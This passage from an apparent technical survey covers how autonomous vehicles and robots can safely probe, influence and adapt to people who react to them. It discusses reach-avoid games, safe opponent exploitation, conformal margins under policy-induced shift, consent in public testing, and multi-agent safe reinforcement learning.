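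A car may not need to probe at all. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) compared a simulated freeway planner that was given every driver's hidden traits with one that treated all drivers as alike. Planners that inferred the traits performed nearly as well as the one that was given them, especially when the traits were correlated with something measurable. If impatient drivers also tend to drive fast, a car can infer much of what it needs from their speed. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes active tests as a promising complement to passive prediction, which suggests they are far from standard.

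### Influence with a way out

Edging forward also persuades people to stop. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) let a robot use this influence only while it still has a safe alternative. They simulated a robot and a person who each reach for an object on a table holding two mugs and two bottles, without knowing which object the other wants. If both head for a bottle, the simulated person usually switches to a mug.

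Their method extends the belief-space filter. In a reach-avoid game, the robot has to get to a goal as well as stay out of the failure set:

$$V(x, b) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max\big\{ \ell(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{d \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}} V(x', b') \big\} \Big\}$$

As before, $g$ is the safety margin. The new function $\ell$ is zero or more once the robot has reached a goal. If $V$ is zero or more, the robot can reach a goal without failing on the way, whatever the person does within $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$. The control bound $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ now depends on the robot's plan. When the robot plans to take a bottle, a neural network predicts how the person will respond, and the bound covers every response whose predicted probability is high enough.

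On average, the robot guarded against about 40 percent of the person's possible control range, compared with a little over 60 percent when the prediction ignored the robot's plan. The difference was much smaller around the times when the person changed goals, which was when influence mattered most.

Each row below covers 1,000 simulated trials:

| Robot | Simulated person | Collisions | Reached a goal | Average time |
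|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | Can be influenced | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Prediction ignores its plan | Can be influenced | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| Uses its influence | Can be influenced | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
| Uses its influence | Never changes goal | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
| Uses its influence | Goes for the robot's object | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

The influencing robot was 24 percent faster than the one whose prediction did not account for its plan. It had five more collisions per 1,000 trials than the worst-case robot, which is too few to show a real difference in safety. It also coped well with a stubborn person. In one trial, it reached for a bottle, detected that the person was not giving way, and took another object.

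Collisions doubled when the simulated person went for whatever the robot wanted, contrary to the network's predictions. Pandya and colleagues, like Hu, suggest switching to the worst-case controller when predictions deteriorate. They didn't test the other robots against this person, so the results don't show how much switching would help. Even the worst-case robot collided in 1.4 percent of trials, because its value function was a learned approximation. That rate might be tolerable for light arms moving slowly but not for cars. Nobody tested the method on real people, who may not give way as readily as a simulated person whose rules the researchers wrote.

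### Spending only what the other has given away

Game theorists have a stricter rule for tests in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each player has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees at least a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each move a third of the time, and the value is zero. The strategy averages zero even against somebody who always plays rock. To earn more, the player has to depart from it, and a clever opponent can exploit that.

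*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the solution that Ganzfried and Sandholm published in 2015. They had earlier conjectured that none could exist. In their solution, the player keeps an allowance that starts at zero and grows when the opponent makes a "gift", a mistake that would benefit even an equilibrium player. The player may use a strategy only if its worst-case loss in the next round is no larger than the allowance.

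Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, forfeit, which loses one point against any move. If the opponent forfeits once, the allowance rises to 1. The player, who suspects that the opponent likes rock, can now play paper with probability 1. If the opponent answers with scissors, the player loses the point and is back at zero, no worse off than with equilibrium play. If the opponent plays rock, the allowance rises to 2.

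The rule counts the expected payoff of the player's strategy against the opponent's move, not the actual winnings, which may be luck. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every move does equally well against the equilibrium strategy, so the allowance stays at zero. The player can't safely exploit even an opponent who has played rock a hundred times in a row, since that opponent may switch to scissors as soon as the player starts playing paper.

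The method needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for large games such as full-size two-player no-limit poker, with its roughly $10^{161}$ decision points. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy the player starts with. This floor is lower, but the player can calculate it.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, check the finished strategy before the agent uses it. Their agent looks for actions that an opponent takes significantly more or less often than an equilibrium player would. It builds a cautious model from these deviations and computes a response that also hedges against the model being wrong. Then it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that response, and rejects the response if that amount exceeds a budget. A wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings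 but cannot raise its worst-case loss above the budget.

In a test on Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, the agent played 800-hand matches against 24 flawed opponents with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. It gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand late in the match. An older approach, which waits for its winnings to confirm a weakness, gained 0.034. The older approach used a tenth of its hands for probes and lost money against three opponents, because the probes kept losing chips without ever confirming or ruling out a weakness. A third agent, which sometimes played an all-out response to the same model, gained slightly more, 0.227, but a perfect opponent could have won 2.04 chips per hand from it.

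The guarantee also held against opponents that adapted. One showed an obvious weakness, then punished the agent for exploiting it. The certified agent lost 0.009 chips per hand, while the same agent without a budget lost 1.25. An audit of 36,000 hands across three small games found no violation.

This kind of safety can delay the gains from exploiting an opponent. Of 12 opponents who deviated slightly everywhere, the agent had enough evidence to exploit only 1 after 800 hands and 7 after 5,000. Li and Huang's budget is also more permissive than the rule about gifts, because the opponent doesn't have to make a mistake first. At 0.15 chips per hand, the worst-case expected loss over 800 hands is 120 chips.

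### Why earlier gains cannot pay for a collision

In a zero-sum game, once a player returns to an equilibrium strategy, the opponent cannot hold their expected payoff below the value of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players have something to gain from each other, as road users do, so an opponent playing grim trigger can do lasting damage by refusing to cooperate ever again after one defection. Ganzfried (2022) notes in *Safe Equilibrium* that the usual definition of a safe strategy applies only to two-player zero-sum games.

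He analyzes Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each driver swerves 90 percent of the time, and they crash in 1 percent of encounters. If the crash payoff is −1,000 instead, each swerves 99.9 percent of the time, and they crash once in a million encounters. A car with a thousand such encounters a day would still crash about once every 1,000 days. As long as the crash payoff is finite, drivers in this equilibrium will sometimes crash.

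Ganzfried's own solution assumes the other driver acts rationally with some probability and does the most harmful thing otherwise. With his original payoffs, the driver should always swerve once the chance of harmful behavior exceeds 10 percent. He suggests designers may want to assume a higher chance in domains like driving, where lives are at risk.

The allowance makes even less sense on a street. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians wave the car through and save it ten seconds each. Under the rule about gifts, the car could use those 10,000 seconds to justify a risky test of the next pedestrian, who saved it no time and would be the one to get hurt. There is also no sensible way to decide how many saved seconds offset an injury. The car can use saved time for tests that might waste time, but each test also has to stay within the limits that protect people from harm.

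Every test should pass through the safety filter. A car creeping at 1 meter per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 m/s², needs 0.4 meters to stop. If it always stops at least that far short of the crossing traffic, it can test whether drivers slow down without relying on them to do so. At 5 meters per second, it would need 4 meters. The cautious test is less informative, because drivers have less reason to react to a car that can obviously stop.

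Some tests can't pass such a filter. When a car brakes to see whether the driver behind is paying attention, safety depends on that driver's reaction, which is what the car is trying to find out. A filter also has to cover people outside the test. An oncoming driver who brakes for the creeping car may be hit from behind, even if the creeping car touches nobody.

### People who never agreed to the test

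A successful test saves the passenger ten seconds, but the pedestrian bears much of the risk and probably doesn't know the car is testing her. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that a road user's exposure to risk should take account of vulnerability, voluntariness and consent. All three support a stricter limit on the pedestrian's risk than on the passenger's.

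The limit on risk should apply to each person as well as to each test. If the car tests the same commuter on 250 mornings a year, a one in a million chance of injury per test adds up to a yearly risk of 1 in 4,000.

Researchers can ask for consent when they control the setting. For *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), volunteers signed consent forms and crossed in front of a real vehicle that started 4.3 meters away. A safety passenger could stop it manually. The researchers told volunteers that the vehicle might slow down for them or try to pass first, and that the passenger would abort the run if they were in danger. This is much fairer than testing strangers, but people who know that someone will stop the vehicle may take chances they would avoid on a street. The researchers also have to assume that volunteers value their time as they would in daily life.

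Asking everyone in a public place for consent is rarely possible. In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), researchers had hidden operators steer trash-barrel robots among people. Cornell University's review board waived some elements of informed consent because the risk was minimal and the study would have been impracticable otherwise. The researchers asked people for consent after they had interacted with a robot, but did not ask passersby who were only incidentally involved. They acknowledge that hiding the operators was arguably deception. Minimal risk is a reasonable judgment for a slow trash barrel, but it would be hard to defend for a car that brakes in front of a distracted driver.

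*Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that companies testing automated vehicles on public roads are essentially experimenting on everyone they encounter. Such testing meets the definition of research in the Common Rule, the main US regulation for federally funded research on people. Riders can consent, but companies cannot ask every pedestrian. The closest precedent the paper finds is emergency medicine, where researchers may treat patients who cannot consent if they first consult the community. It argues that approval by public authorities meets many of the same aims, and that companies should share their data with the public in return.

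This is a reasonable basis for ordinary road testing, where the risk comes from a car trying to drive well. Deliberate probes need more specific approval. A city that lets a company test driverless cars has not necessarily agreed to let the cars edge into people's lanes to find out who is paying attention. Before the city decides, the company should disclose which probes the cars will use, how often they may test the same person, and what will make them stop probing.

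## Updating the policy when others react to it

Suppose a car makes a thousand turns at its corner, keeping an extra 2 meters from every pedestrian's predicted path, and the pedestrians rarely stray more than 1 meter from those paths. The car may have been too careful, so its engineers would like to narrow the margin. But a narrower margin is a new policy, and pedestrians may react differently to it. This policy-induced shift could make the thousand turns a poor guide to their behavior.

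Measuring again after the update doesn't solve the problem, because the new measurements lead to another margin and another policy, and people will react to that one too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by assuming a limit on how strongly people can react to a change in the car's driving, and widening each new margin by the largest reaction the update could cause.

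### From one margin to the next

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repeat the ordinary conformal calculation, which sets a margin from past errors, for each new policy:

1. The engineers choose a starting margin wide enough to be safe. The car plans a path that keeps this much extra distance from everyone's predicted path.
2. The car drives the same plan many times and records, for each run, the largest distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual position.
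3. From these errors it calculates $q$, the margin that the current policy needed.
4. It adds an allowance for how far the next policy could shift people's paths. The sum is the new margin.
5. It plans a new path with the new margin and returns to step 2.

Step 3 corrects for limited data. With 1,000 runs and a target of 90 percent, ordinary conformal prediction takes the 901st smallest error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues take the 939th, which gives 95 percent confidence that the margin is wide enough. At each update, there is up to a 5 percent chance that the margin is too narrow, so on average, one margin in 20 could be.

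Step 4 looks circular. The allowance depends on how much the policy changes, which depends on the new margin, which includes the allowance. If $r$ is the current margin and $r'$ the new one, the requirement is

$$r' = q + \kappa\,|r' - r|$$

The number $\kappa$ (kappa) is how far people's paths can shift for each meter of change in the margin. It is the car's sensitivity to the margin multiplied by the pedestrian's sensitivity to the car. For example, if changing the margin by 1 meter changes the car's speed by at most 0.5 meters per second, and each meter per second of change in speed shifts a pedestrian's path by at most 0.4 meters, then $\kappa$ is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

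Solving the equation for $r'$ gives one rule for a smaller margin and one for a larger margin:

$$r' = \frac{q + \kappa r}{1 + \kappa} \ \text{ if } q \le r, \qquad r' = \frac{q - \kappa r}{1 - \kappa} \ \text{ if } q > r$$

If $\kappa = 0.2$, the current margin is 2.0 meters and $q$ is 1.0 meter, the new margin is (1.0 + 0.4)/1.2 = 1.17 meters. This reduction of 0.83 meters can shift people's paths by at most 0.17 meters, which the new margin covers by adding 0.17 to $q$. Without this allowance, the engineers would have chosen 1.0 meter when people might have needed 1.2. If $q$ stays at 1.0, the next two margins are 1.03 and 1.00 meters, because the allowance shrinks as each update changes the margin less.

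The rule can also increase the margin, for example from 1.0 meter to 1.25 meters when $q$ is 1.2. A $q$ far above the current margin should worry the engineers, since the allowance was supposed to cover people's reactions. Either people react more strongly than $\kappa$ allows, or the street has changed for some other reason.

### How large κ may be

The safety guarantee for each new policy doesn't require a small $\kappa$. A computer can search for the new margin by trying a value, planning a path with it, measuring how much the plan has changed, and checking that the margin covers people's possible reaction to the change. The guarantee holds if the search succeeds, the limit on people's reactions is correct, and the car can find a path that keeps the margin.

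The formulas avoid this search, but they require $\kappa$ to be below 1. Under the rule for a larger margin, a $\kappa$ of 1 would mean that every meter added to the margin could provoke another meter of movement, so no margin would be wide enough. Even a $\kappa$ of 0.9 would raise the new margin in the last example from 1.25 to 3.0 meters.

The proof that the margin eventually settles requires $\kappa$ below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, each update multiplies the distance from the final margin by at most $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$. At $\kappa = 0.2$ this factor is 0.5, so the distance at least halves each time. At $\kappa = 0.6$ the factor is 3, and the proof no longer rules out the margin swinging back and forth. If it did swing, each policy could still be safe, but the car would keep changing its behavior and people would have to keep adjusting.

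### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian walked at a steady pace but moved away from the car, more strongly as it came closer, and the predictor did not model this reaction. They ran each policy 1,000 times, aiming to keep the pedestrian inside the predicted region in 90 percent of runs. The margin shrank and settled near 0.78 meters, the car's route improved, and the method met its target throughout.

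When the researchers omitted the allowance, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the region fell to nearly zero in the early episodes, then recovered once the margin stopped changing. The drop was this large because the pedestrian's random movement added up to only about 11 centimeters in each direction over a run. The error was therefore similar in nearly every run, and a moderate shift put almost all of the runs outside the region. This pedestrian left the region by moving away from the car, but someone who reacts by darting across would be in much more danger.

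In the other study, a quadcopter flew among five others, with 200 runs per policy and a $\kappa$ of 0.6. The margin fell from 8 meters to 3.8 after one update and to about 1 meter after five. This $\kappa$ is too high for the proof of convergence, but the proof allows for the worst combination of growing and shrinking margins. For updates that only shrink the margin, the factor is $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, or 0.75, which may explain why the margin settled anyway.

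Omitting the allowance did little harm here, and no version of the method had a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had all trained together with the same collision-avoiding policy, so that policy was already adapted to careful neighbors and their behavior hardly changed when the margin shrank. A team that tests an update only among copies of its own cars could get the same reassuring result and learn little about how pedestrians would react.

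The study also took the largest of the five quadcopters' separate margins and treated it as covering all five at once. That doesn't follow, because five separate 10 percent risks can add up to 50 percent. Coverage stayed above 90 percent in the experiment, but scoring each run by its largest error, as Rahaman and colleagues do, would be safer.

### Starting with no margin at all

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) address the same problem from the opposite starting point, a vehicle with no margin. The vehicle measures its prediction errors and moves most of the way toward the margin implied by those errors, repeating this until the margin almost stops changing. They prove that the process converges if a combined sensitivity, similar to $\kappa$, is below 1. The safety guarantee covers only the final policy, not the intermediate ones.

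In simulation, vehicles crossed a circle toward opposite sides, with 200 test runs per method. The predicted region was supposed to miss the other vehicles at most 15 percent of the time with two vehicles and 10 percent with three.

| Vehicles | Method | Collisions | Reached the goal safely | Missed by the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No margin | 43% | 57% | – |
| Two | Margin calculated once | 0% | 90.5% | 0.3% |
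| Two | Recalculated | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% |
| Two | Recalculated, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 97% | 4.1% |
| Three | No margin | 35.2% | 24.5% | – |
| Three | Margin calculated once | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Three | Recalculated | 1.0% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
| Three | Recalculated, predictor retrained | 0% | 97% | 7.1% |

Ignoring people's reactions can make a margin too wide as well as too narrow. With two vehicles, a margin calculated only once was so wide that the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three, it was too narrow, and the region missed four times as often as it should have. All the methods used the same total amount of data, so the improvement came from spreading the data over several policies.

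With three vehicles, the recalculated margin met the stopping rule after four rounds, but it began to change again when Binny and Dixit let the process continue, so a margin that stays the same for one round may not have settled. Their method also starts with the policy in the "no margin" rows, which is acceptable only in a simulator. Of the two starting points, only the wide margin used by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues makes sense on a street.

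### What the guarantee assumes about people

The wide-margin method needs a limit on how strongly people react, which is hard to obtain. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for it, but the formula multiplies small sensitivities over every time step, and they acknowledge that the result can be far too cautious. For their own simulated pedestrian, with the car always at least 0.8 meters away, the formula allows a 1 meter per second change in the car's speed to shift her path by about 190 meters, even though she couldn't walk more than about 8 meters in a five-second run.

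They suggest estimating the limit instead by trying several margins and measuring how much the plan and the other actor's path change. A simulator can run the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, against two policies, but on a street she crosses once in front of one policy, and nobody observes what she would have done in front of the other. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, lists this missing comparison among the central difficulties. Trying several margins on real people also needs its own limit on risk.

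A fixed limit on reactions also suits smooth adjustments better than decisions such as whether to cross a road. Suppose a pedestrian waits for a car approaching at 5.0 meters per second but crosses in front of one approaching at 4.9. After walking for two seconds at a normal pace, she is 2.8 meters from where she would have been if she had waited. A change of 0.1 meters per second in the car's speed caused this difference, so the limit must be at least 28 meters for each meter per second. With the car's sensitivity from the earlier example, $\kappa$ would be 14. The rule for a smaller margin still works at this value, but narrows a 2-meter margin only to 1.93 meters.

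Engineers also need a starting margin they know is safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest one wide enough for any policy the car might use, which amounts to a worst-case control bound. With a margin that wide, a car may never turn at a busy corner. If so, its first thousand runs would show only how people behave around a car that waits.

For a limit of 1 in 100,000 per turn, the correction in step 3 needs about 15 billion runs before each update, far more than the roughly 100,000 records that ordinary conformal prediction needs. The exact calculation that Binny and Dixit use would reduce the number of runs to about 300,000, which would take ten months at a thousand turns a day.

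The method also treats the runs under one policy as independent samples of how people react to it, but people remember earlier policies. A car that makes a thousand turns a day finishes its batch in a day, when a commuter has met the new policy only once or twice. The measured $q$ then reflects habits she formed around the old one. Arora's algorithm discards the first episodes under each new policy for this reason, and a car could do the same, but commuters may need weeks to adjust. A strategic person is a worse problem, because she could walk predictably while the car is measuring and exploit the narrower margin afterward.

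While the car is driving, Prashar's own method flags other vehicles whose behavior departs from the training data, estimates how much the ego car's influence may have changed their behavior, and widens the regions around them. This could detect a reaction the engineers never allowed for, but only once it has begun. The method works best as an addition to the allowance, with a worst-case safety filter as a backup for both.

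### A game of chicken at walking pace

The idea that people will exploit a cautious car came from game theory before there was much evidence for it. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist at a crosswalk who can tell whether an approaching car is automated. The automated car always does best by stopping, so the cyclist rides across, for a payoff of 20, instead of yielding, for a payoff of 3. A fine lowers the payoff for riding across to 5, and Michieli and Badia assume that the new traffic rules raise the payoff for yielding to 15, so the cyclist yields and the car goes. They chose all these numbers themselves. In their simulations, collisions became rarer as the share of automated cars rose, even though cyclists grew bolder.

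Sequential Chicken models the same conflict as a series of decisions. It divides both paths into squares, and on each turn the pedestrian and the car simultaneously advance one square or two. Both lose time by going slowly, and a crash counts as a loss of a fixed number of seconds for each, which represents the delay a person would accept to avoid it. A computer solves the choices nearest the crossing point first and uses their values as the payoffs for earlier choices.

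Suppose both agents are three squares from the crossing point, and they crash if both are within one square of it. If both go fast, they crash immediately. If both go slowly, they end up two squares away, and every combination of moves from there ends in a crash. They avoid a crash only if one goes fast and the other slowly, so each does best to choose almost at random. Farther away, each yields less often because there is still time for the other to give way. Once one yields and the other doesn't, the order of crossing is settled and both go fast.

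As in ordinary Chicken, the solution always leaves some chance of a crash, and this threat gives the pedestrian a reason to wait. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* discusses a milder threat, in which the vehicle comes uncomfortably close without touching anyone.

In that experiment, the model controlled a real vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers made 20 crossings. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 meters per second, and the volunteers had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their usual pace. The vehicle and pedestrian were on course for a conflict in 572 of the 5,773 recorded moments, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57 percent of those. This percentage is a poor measure of who dominates, because the experimenter kept the contests close by moving the vehicle's starting point closer after the pedestrian won and farther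 back after the pedestrian lost.

The volunteers became more likely to yield as they approached the crossing point, as the model predicts. In the best fit, a crash was only as bad as a 3-second delay, whereas the vehicle's own software used 100 seconds. Three seconds is far too low for a real collision, but the volunteers faced a very slow vehicle with a passenger ready to stop it, and the model counts coming uncomfortably close as a crash. The fit also failed in the last meter, where the model predicted that about half the volunteers would yield and almost all of them did.

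The passenger made three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. The volunteers involved all said they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three cases are few, but they show people taking advantage of a safety guarantee once they know about it. The analysis pools each volunteer's 20 crossings, so it doesn't show whether people grew bolder with practice.

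### Drivers around cautious cars

In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) compared three policies for automated cars by having 50 licensed drivers encounter them in a virtual-reality simulator. The cars always yielded, never yielded, or imitated human drivers. Where neither side clearly had the right of way, the person went first in 36 of 49 trials against the car that always yielded, 30 of 50 against the car that imitated human drivers, and 3 of 50 against the car that never yielded.

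Much of that difference is mechanical, because a car that stops lets the other driver go. But Broaddus and colleagues also fitted a simple model that predicts a driver's acceleration from the recent positions of both cars. Even in trials where the automated car crossed first, people accelerated earlier when facing the yielding car. The yielding car had only 13 such trials, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The study is still good evidence that data collected with one policy can mislead engineers about another.

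The largest field comparison comes from recordings by Waymo's cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in front of an ordinary car nearby. The median gap was 7.58 meters in front of Waymos and 9.57 meters in front of ordinary cars. Among cars traveling at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 meters.

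Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for why drivers leave less room when they cut in front of a Waymo. Drivers may exploit a car that they expect to give way, or they may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably and so feel safe with less room. Speed could also explain the smaller gaps, whatever drivers believe about Waymo. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it was, compared with 3.8 km/h for other cars, and a driver who is pulling away needs less room. This difference remains when the cars behind are matched for speed. Gaps under 5 meters were also rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1 percent) than in front of other cars (14.4 percent). There is fairly strong evidence that drivers leave automated cars less room, but only weak evidence that they are exploiting them.

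The study recommends that automated cars plan for at least 2 meters of extra buffer. Following this advice changes the car's policy, and more drivers may cut in when the car leaves more room, so engineers would have to measure the gaps again.

Smaller studies suggest that people react to what they believe about a car as well as to how it drives. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) summarizes a field test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around automated cars, and another in which drivers behaved differently only when they could see that the car was automated. People can therefore keep reacting to a car's old policy after it has changed. In a virtual-reality study, *Pedestrian Behavior Interacting with Autonomous Vehicles during Unmarked Midblock Multilane Crossings* (2023), people's past walking habits did not significantly predict how they crossed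 in front of automated cars. The researchers concluded that experience with the cars themselves matters more, so there is reason to expect people to form habits as they meet more of them.

People can also become more cautious. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), 5 of 13 drivers reported taking the initiative around automated vehicles, while 7 became more conservative. Several found the vehicles aggressive, and one let them go ahead for that reason. An allowance that works in both directions, like the one in the margin rule, fits this evidence better than a correction that assumes everyone will become bolder.

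The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars in San Francisco, long known for their extreme caution, now drive much more assertively. One driver watched two of them change lanes in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. In InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, a driver named Rojas says she goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. These are anecdotes, but together they describe the most dangerous period after an update, when people still have the habits they formed around the old version. If a new version takes its turn at stop signs, it still has to brake for drivers like Rojas, who may not know about the change.

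## Training among other learning agents

People take days or weeks to get used to a new version of a car, but oncoming cars that run learning software may change after every batch of data, while the ego car is still learning from the previous batch. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), each agent's learning changes the environment for all the others. Suppose the ego car learns that it can turn into a four-second gap because oncoming cars brake for it. Those cars then learn that holding their speed saves time, and the gap becomes dangerous although the ego car's policy hasn't changed.

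Multi-agent safe reinforcement learning trains several learners together to keep them within safety limits. Most of the research is on teams, such as warehouse robots or drone swarms, whose members share a goal.

### One budget for the whole team

The usual model is the constrained Markov game. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, define it for a team in which every agent receives the same reward $r(s, \mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{a}$ lists the actions of all the agents. A shared cost $c(s, \mathbf{a})$, zero or more, measures harm, and the team has a cost budget $d$ for each episode. If $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected totals of reward and cost, the team looks for policies $\theta$ that do the following:

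$$\text{maximize } J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d$$

This is the single-agent constraint with everyone's actions in the reward and the cost. A common way to enforce it is to charge a price for harm. The learner maximizes $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, and after each batch of episodes the algorithm adjusts the price $\lambda$, called a penalty multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\theta_k) - d)\}$$

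The price rises while the team exceeds its budget and falls while the team stays below it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast.

Suppose a team of warehouse robots can work boldly, earning 10 points per episode with an average of 0.25 collisions, or carefully, earning 8 points with 0.01 collisions. The budget is 0.05 collisions per episode, the penalty per collision $\lambda$ starts at zero, and its step size $\eta$ is 5. Careful work scores better only when $\lambda$ exceeds 2/0.24, or about 8.3. Each bold batch raises $\lambda$ by 5 × 0.20 = 1, so the robots work boldly for nine batches. At 100 episodes per batch, they have about 225 collisions before switching to careful work.

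Careful work then stays below the budget, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.2 per batch until bold work scores higher again. In the long run, one batch in six is bold, and the average is exactly 0.05 collisions per episode. Real algorithms change policies gradually, so they would not alternate this sharply. But $\lambda$ would still rise only after the team had exceeded its budget, and the budget would still limit only the average. Both limitations are acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse with people in it.

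A shared penalty also doesn't show which agent should change. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots carrying a rigid load toward an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward. If all three receive the same penalty, their corrections conflict and the team gets stuck. Their method instead calculates how much a small change in each robot's action would have changed the violation, and divides the penalty in proportion. If the three influences are 3, 1 and 1, the robots receive 60, 20 and 20 percent of the penalty. In simulation, teams trained this way completed the transport task safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as teams trained with other constrained methods.

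The shares measure influence, not fault, so a robot that was already pushing the right way can still receive the largest share. The method also penalizes only the deepest violation in an episode, so a load that scrapes along a wall for ten seconds receives the same penalty as one that touches it once to the same depth.

### Shields that rest on promises

A shield, or safety filter, blocks harmful actions, whereas a penalty only discourages them. In a team, whether one agent's action is safe may depend on what another agent does. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) reduces the problem to two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. At a one-lane bridge, 1 means entering and 0 means waiting. Suppose the team earns most when car A enters and car B waits.

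A central shield checks both proposals together and permits three of the four combinations, including the best one. But it has to communicate with every car at every moment, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of cars. Ten cars with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations.

Split shields avoid this by giving each car its own list of permitted actions. If a car may do only what is safe whatever the other does, neither car may ever enter the bridge. An earlier, less strict method by Melcer and colleagues starts from a safe pair of actions, here both cars waiting, and adds an action to one car's list whenever every resulting combination is still safe. At the bridge, the car that the method processes first gets permission to enter, which may be the wrong car.

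Adalat and colleagues add contracts. For example, car B promises always to wait, and car A's shield relies on that promise to let A enter. Promises can also depend on time, so B might promise to wait only until A has left the bridge. Each car's safety may rest on the other's promise, and if each promise held only as long as the other did, both could fail at once. Adalat and colleagues therefore check the whole contract together. The promises must jointly imply that the team is safe, and a computer search must confirm that no combination of permitted actions can ever break a promise. Brorholt and colleagues had earlier avoided circular dependence by putting the agents in order and letting each rely only on those before it.

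During training, the team tries different contracts from a certified library and learns which earns the most reward. A poor choice reduces the team's reward but does not compromise safety. Certifying the contracts requires a finite model of the environment that captures everything relevant to safety, which is realistic for a warehouse but much less so for a street.

### A fixed controller under a learned plan

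*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned planner with a fixed controller. Every few time steps, the planner gives each agent a nearby position to aim for. The controller steers the agent toward it and alters any movement that would break a safety limit.

In simplified form, let $h$ be the required distance between two drones minus their actual distance, so the drones are safe when $h \le 0$. The controller adds a variable $\mu \ge 0$ for the spare room and requires

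$$h + \mu = 0$$

If the drones must stay at least 3 meters apart and are 5 meters apart, $h$ is −2 and $\mu$ is 2. All combinations of state and spare room that satisfy the equation form the constraint manifold. The controller allows only movements that stay on this manifold, so moving one meter closer uses one meter of spare room. The spare room shrinks more slowly as it runs out and cannot fall below zero. The planner can explore freely within these limits, even before it has learned anything.

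The researchers tested this on six simulated tasks with ground robots and drones. The safety rate is the share of agents that stayed safe for a whole run:

| Method | Safety rate across tasks | Success rate across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Head straight for the goal | 32–74% | 32–74% |
| Add the controller | 97–99.6% | 43–95% |
| Add the controller and the learned planner | 98.6–99.9% | 65–99% |

The controller provides most of the safety, and the planner keeps agents from getting stuck. Methods that relied on penalties or multipliers were unsafe early in training, before their networks had learned much, while this method stayed close to fully safe throughout. Training took 8 to 10 hours with this controller and more than five days with a comparable filter that solves an optimization problem at every step.

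The planner trained with only three agents. In tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size, safety remained almost perfect, while the other learned methods often failed. This is strong evidence that the controller can handle crowding, which makes sense because each agent considers only its nearest neighbors.

The 99.8 percent rate is per agent, so a run with 21 agents would include a violation roughly 2 to 4 percent of the time. The theorem rules out violations, but it assumes continuous motion. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to discrete time steps, limited sensing and neighbors that the controller left out.

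### When one car does not brake

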